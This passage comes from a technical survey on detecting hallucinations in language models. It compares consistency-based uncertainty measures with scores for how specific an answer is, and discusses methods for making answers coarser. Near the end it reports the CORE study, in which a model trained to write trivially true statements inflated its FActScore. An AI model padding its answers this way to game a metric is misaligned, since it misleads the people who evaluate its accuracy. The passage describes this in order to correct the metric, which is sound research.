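A detector with access to the model could use information beyond the matrix. The full version of semantic entropy already weights clusters by token probabilities, but when all the answers fall into one cluster, its weight is 1 and the entropy is still 0.

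*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the model's raw token scores. Turning raw scores into probabilities discards their overall level, which may show how familiar the model is with a subject. The method averages the raw scores over the tokens of the answers in a cluster and treats low scores as a sign of uncertainty. On questions where all the answers formed one cluster, this measure had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 across two models and two datasets. Liu found a similar AUROC, 0.60, for the average entropy of the token probabilities on single-cluster questions from TruthfulQA.

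So token scores contain information that the comparison matrix lacks, but both tests measured whether the answers were right, not how specific they were. The scores could make set C look more or less reliable than set A without showing whether an answer gives the town. Set C might look more reliable if the model can identify the chemist as European but can't name the town, because it could then give the word "Europe" a high probability. Set C could also look less reliable, because a vague answer can be phrased in many ways and the probability is spread over all of them.

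Answers from other models are another source of outside information. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* compares a model's answers with those of a few similar-sized models. It found that when each model's own answers agreed, the models disagreed with each other more on wrong answers. If the other models named Lyon, a strict comparison would count "somewhere in Europe" as different, but if they were equally vague, set C would again look perfect.

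### Could the question supply it?

Several of these methods already include the question in the comparison, which shows what kind of answer the user needs. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their encoder without the question, the mean AUROC of their best detector fell from 0.759 to 0.742.

In their encoder, however, the question affects only which differences between answers matter. The similarity of two answers is the dot product of their unit-length vectors, so identical answers score 1 for any question. Ten copies of "Europe" therefore produce the same similarity matrix for "Where was the chemist born?" as for "On which continent was the chemist born?", although "Europe" fully answers only the second.

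The argument might not apply to a detector that asks a judge whether two answers must refer to the same town. The correct reply would be "yes" for two copies of "Lyon" but "no" for two copies of "somewhere in Europe", because two biographers who both write that may have different towns in mind. The matrices for sets A and C would then differ. But the judge would be checking whether an answer identifies a town, not whether two answers mean the same thing, and it could do that with the question and a single answer.

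## Scoring how much an answer says as well as how stable it is

Agreement alone can't distinguish ten answers of "Lyon" from ten answers of "somewhere in Europe", so a detector also needs to measure how far an answer narrows down the possibilities. It can do this without knowing whether the answer is true, since "in 1879" covers one year and "in the 1870s" covers ten.

### The information in a date or a place

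Ellinger and Groh define informativeness as the share of the initial uncertainty that an answer removes:

G = log(Ω_prior / Ω_answer) / log(Ω_prior / Ω_finest)

Ω_prior is the size of the range of possibilities before the answer, Ω_answer is its size after the answer, and Ω_finest is the size it would have after the most precise answer. For dates, the size is the length of the interval in years, starting from 1,000 years. For places, it is a number of cities, starting from the 1,092 in the dataset. The sizes for regions, countries and continents are the geometric means of the number of these cities in each region, country and continent.

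| Date | Years left | G | Place | Cities left | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1/365 | 1.000 | City | 1 | 1.000 |
| Month | 1/12 | 0.733 | Region | 4.18 | 0.796 |
| Year | 1 | 0.539 | Country | 32 | 0.505 |
| Decade | 10 | 0.360 | Continent | 306.81 | 0.181 |
| Century | 100 | 0.180 | | | |

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold narrowing adds 0.180, whether from a century to a decade or from a decade to a year.

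The utility of a correct answer is its G, while a wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail and no answer scores 0. Einstein was born on March 14, 1879, so "March 14, 1879" scores 1, "1879" scores 0.539 and "the 1870s" scores 0.360. "March 10, 1879" scores −1, although it contains the right year.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting the day right, 90% for the year and 98% for the decade. These invented chances give the following expected utilities:

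| Answer | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The day | 0.40 × 1 − 0.60 | −0.20 |
| The year | 0.90 × 0.539 − 0.10 | 0.39 |
| The decade | 0.98 × 0.360 − 0.02 | 0.33 |

The year is the best choice here. The day would be better only if its chance of being right rose above 69%. In general, an answer is better than none if its chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + G). This threshold is higher for coarser answers because they earn less when right, rising from 50% for a day or a city to 65% for a year and 85% for a continent.

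### Training models to answer at the level their samples support

Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to choose how specific to be. Most of the training questions are about when and where well-known people were born and died. The target is again the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 samples support, and a program rewrites the model's own answers to state it. If no value has enough support, the target is "I don't know". The targets are based only on agreement among the samples, so this method needs no reference answers.

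A much smaller set of questions, weighted at 5% in training, covers other subjects, such as who founded a company. For these, the target is the most specific correct answer to which the model assigns a higher probability than to 20 wrong alternatives, provided the correct answers at every coarser level also pass this test.

The table shows average utility on people who were not in the models' training data. "Best single level" is a strong baseline because it coarsens the original model's answers to a single level, chosen after the test as the one with the highest utility.

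| Model | Dates: original | Dates: trained | Dates: best single level | Places: original | Places: trained | Places: best single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

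Training helped the three smaller models on both kinds of question. Gemma improved on dates, but shortening all its dates to just the year would have worked better.

Much of the gain depends on the penalty for errors. When Ellinger and Groh scored wrong answers 0 instead of −1, all four trained models did worse on places than the originals. The training had made them wrong less often but had also removed some correct detail from their answers.

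Training also can't correct an error that all the samples share. Before training, Gemma said the chemist Harold Urey was born on January 29, 1898, and all 20 of its samples gave that year. After training it answered "1898", but he was born in 1893. The method worked as intended for the film director David Lean, who died on April 16, 1991: the answer changed from "April 20, 1991" to "April 1991".

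Another of their tests shows why a score needs to measure amounts, not just rank answers. They compared answers to questions such as who wrote a book. Correct answers ranked above no answer, and no answer ranked above wrong ones. If both answers were correct, the more specific one won. Under this rule, the stock reply that the book "was written by an author" won more often than it lost against every model, trained or not, because it can't be wrong and the rule doesn't consider how little it says.

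### Replacing uncertain details in longer texts

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to long answers without training the model. Their method, Selective Abstraction, has five steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into single claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions and states its confidence in each. "Born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe".
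4. The program picks the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version qualifies.
5. The model combines the chosen versions into a new text.

The confidence is the model's own estimate, so this isn't a consistency detector, although agreement between samples could in principle take its place.

To evaluate the method, Goren and colleagues measure risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims for which a fact-checking program finds no support in Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that the new text keeps. They calculate the information in a claim as

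I = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore gets an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" gets 0.28. "Is a person" gets 0 because it is true of everyone listed.

A higher threshold lowers both risk and coverage. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b wrote an account of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak in which 26% of the claims were unsupported. A threshold of 90 reduced this to 14% and kept 83% of the information, while a threshold of 98 reduced it to 6% and kept 47%.

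Goren and colleagues tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They summarised each trade-off by the area under the curve of risk against coverage, where lower is better. Making uncertain claims coarser reduced this area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions, compared with deleting the claims. The largest reduction, 36%, was for GPT-5.2's biographies. The average reductions were 7% and 8% when compared with letting the model revise each uncertain claim freely.

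### The case for coarse answers

These results support treating a coarse answer as a legitimate response to limited knowledge. Goren and colleagues cite Google's chatbot Bard, which said in a 2023 demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, a claim that was wrong by nearly two decades. Without the word "first", the statement would have been true and still informative, whereas a refusal would have given the reader no information. A detector that treated the coarser statement as an error would favour models that guess.

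But coarser answers lose detail, and the gain in correctness doesn't always make up for it. Goren and colleagues had three language-model judges compare the usefulness of 100 original answers and their coarser versions, considering both correctness and detail. By majority vote, the coarser version won 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For GPT-5.2, however, the original won 12 of 20 comparisons and the coarser version only 3. In many of these cases the two versions were about equally correct, so removing detail had done little to improve correctness.

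Very high thresholds can also produce sentences with almost no information. At a threshold of 98, a biography of the film director George Cukor kept 18% of its information and ended with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

A coarse answer is the right one when a more specific answer would probably have been wrong. Agreement on "somewhere in Europe" doesn't show whether the model could have named the town. A detector should report that the answer is coarse and let the user decide whether it is good enough.

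### Two numbers for sets A and C

A detector can't use Ellinger and Groh's utility, because calculating it requires a reference answer. Without one, nobody can tell whether "1879" should score 0.539 or −1. Ellinger and Groh use it to compare models and choose training settings. Informativeness requires only the answer, so a detector could report it next to a measure of stability. The table shows both for the four sets, measuring stability by strict semantic entropy after removing the hedges. The last column gives the most specific value that at least eight of the ten answers support.

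| Set | Semantic entropy | Informativeness of the answers | Value with enough support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Lyon" | 0 | 1.000 | Lyon (1.000) |
| B: three cities | 1.03 | 1.000 | Europe (0.181) |
| C: "somewhere in Europe" | 0 | 0.181 | Europe (0.181) |
| D: three cities, hedged | 1.03 | 1.000 | Europe (0.181) |

Sets A and C now differ, and neither looks like an error. Both are stable, but A is precise and C is coarse. The last column shows that sets B and C support the same conclusion, but each answer in set B is far more specific than the samples justify.

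When the two numbers are merged into one score, the ranking of answers can depend on the formula. Multiplying contradiction-rate confidence by informativeness gives 0.5 for "Lyon" in set B and 0.181 for "somewhere in Europe" in set C, so the unstable guess ranks higher. Using the confidence as the chance of being right in the utility formula reverses the order, because "Lyon" gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 = 0 and "somewhere in Europe" still gets 0.181.

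The two formulas differ only in how much they penalize an error. If the right town earns 1, the guess is the better choice when the penalty for a wrong town is less than 0.64. A quiz contestant who loses nothing by guessing should say "Lyon", while someone about to order a birth certificate may prefer to know that only the continent is certain. A single score would rank the two answers the same way for both people.

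The second formula also assumes that agreement equals the chance of being right. For Urey's birth year, on which all the samples agreed, it would give 0.539 when the true utility is −1.

Measuring informativeness is harder for answers other than dates and places. In Ellinger and Groh's study, two people judged which of two open-ended answers was more specific, and they initially agreed on 68% of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, matched their final labels 73.5% of the time. Even some answers about places don't fit the hierarchy. "In a small town" doesn't match any of its levels, and Ellinger and Groh treat alternatives such as "either Lyon or Turin" as impossible to evaluate, though both replies rule out some places.

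Counting entities doesn't require a fixed hierarchy, but it is imprecise. For 500 claims, Goren and colleagues compared the values based on Wikidata with estimates by a language model that could search the web. The average difference was 0.135, larger than the 0.11 separating "born in London" from "born in England". Such a score could flag very coarse answers, but it couldn't reliably distinguish neighbouring levels of specificity.

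### Widening an answer until it covers the samples

Some methods use disagreement between samples to decide how specific an answer should be. In DRAG (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), a model reads its own sampled answers and returns the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For example, if the samples are "Hamburg", "Hamburg", "Bonn" and "Berlin", it returns "Germany". If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, the model declines to answer.

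DRAG needs no labels or training. With 20 samples per question, it raised utility in six of the eight combinations of model and question type that Ellinger and Groh tested. DRAG failed in some cases because the smallest model repeated parts of its instructions instead of combining the answers. It produces a new answer rather than a score, so it would return "Europe" for set C with no sign that the answer is coarse.

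Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add a statistical guarantee. They sample 100 answers and have a language model sort them by meaning, because they found clustering with an entailment classifier noisy. They start with the most common answer and add others close to it until the group covers a chosen share of the samples. The model then writes a claim that fits the answers in the group and excludes the rest.

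In set B, a claim covering half of the samples would be "Lyon". A target of 80% would add Turin, which is closer to Lyon than Ghent is, and the claim would become something like "a city in France or Italy". Covering all the samples would require a claim about western Europe.

Jiang and colleagues use questions with known answers to choose the share of samples a claim must cover. They set a target accuracy and an allowed probability that the method's accuracy falls short of it. They calibrated the method for a small Llama model on half of SimpleQA and tested it on the other half. Accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the method hadn't made the answers much coarser than necessary. The guarantee also held on questions from real Google searches. Asking the model to be less specific worked poorly, since the model often replaced a name with "someone" or "something".

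The method needs labels for calibration but not for each new answer. The guarantee covers only whether an answer is true, because the grading accepts any coarser answer that is correct. Set C has a single group from the start, so every target returns "somewhere in Europe". The method can make an unstable answer coarser, but it can't flag one that was already coarse.

It can also produce coarse claims that aren't useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. At a medium level, the model changed a birth date of May 8, 1994 to the year 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that the person was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which doesn't follow from the original.

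Goren and colleagues use a similar calibration to choose the confidence threshold for Selective Abstraction. When they calibrated on 30% of the prompts, the average risk on the rest was close to the target. The match was worse when they calibrated on general questions and tested on biographies, so a guarantee from one kind of question may not hold for another.

### Discounting trivial claims

Coarse statements cause the same problem for measures of factual accuracy. A common measure, FActScore, splits a text into claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer plays football. The model's FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%.

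Their correction weights each claim by how surprising it is. They first list statements that are true of almost anyone in the category, such as "this is a person" or "this person exists". The weight of a claim c is the smallest value of −log p(c | h) over these statements h, where p(c | h) is the estimated probability of the claim given the statement. A classifier trained on the graded probabilities that Chen and colleagues collected for sentence pairs produces these estimates. The program then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim repeats or follows from another. With this correction, the trivial biographies scored 36.2% and the normal ones 49.6%.

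Checking the claims for the score still requires Wikipedia, but calculating the weight doesn't. "Born in Lyon" is less probable than "born in Europe" when all we know about someone is that they are a person, so the weight could measure informativeness without a hierarchy of places. *CORE* doesn't combine the weight with agreement between samples.

However, a surprising claim can be irrelevant to the question. "The chemist played the violin" would get a substantial weight even if the question was where the chemist was born. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) addresses this by weighting claims by importance. When an answer gets the key information wrong, its unweighted accuracy starts low but rises as the answer gets longer, because correct minor claims outnumber the error. A consistency detector that adds an informativeness score would face the same risk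 with long answers, unless it counts only the information that answers the question.
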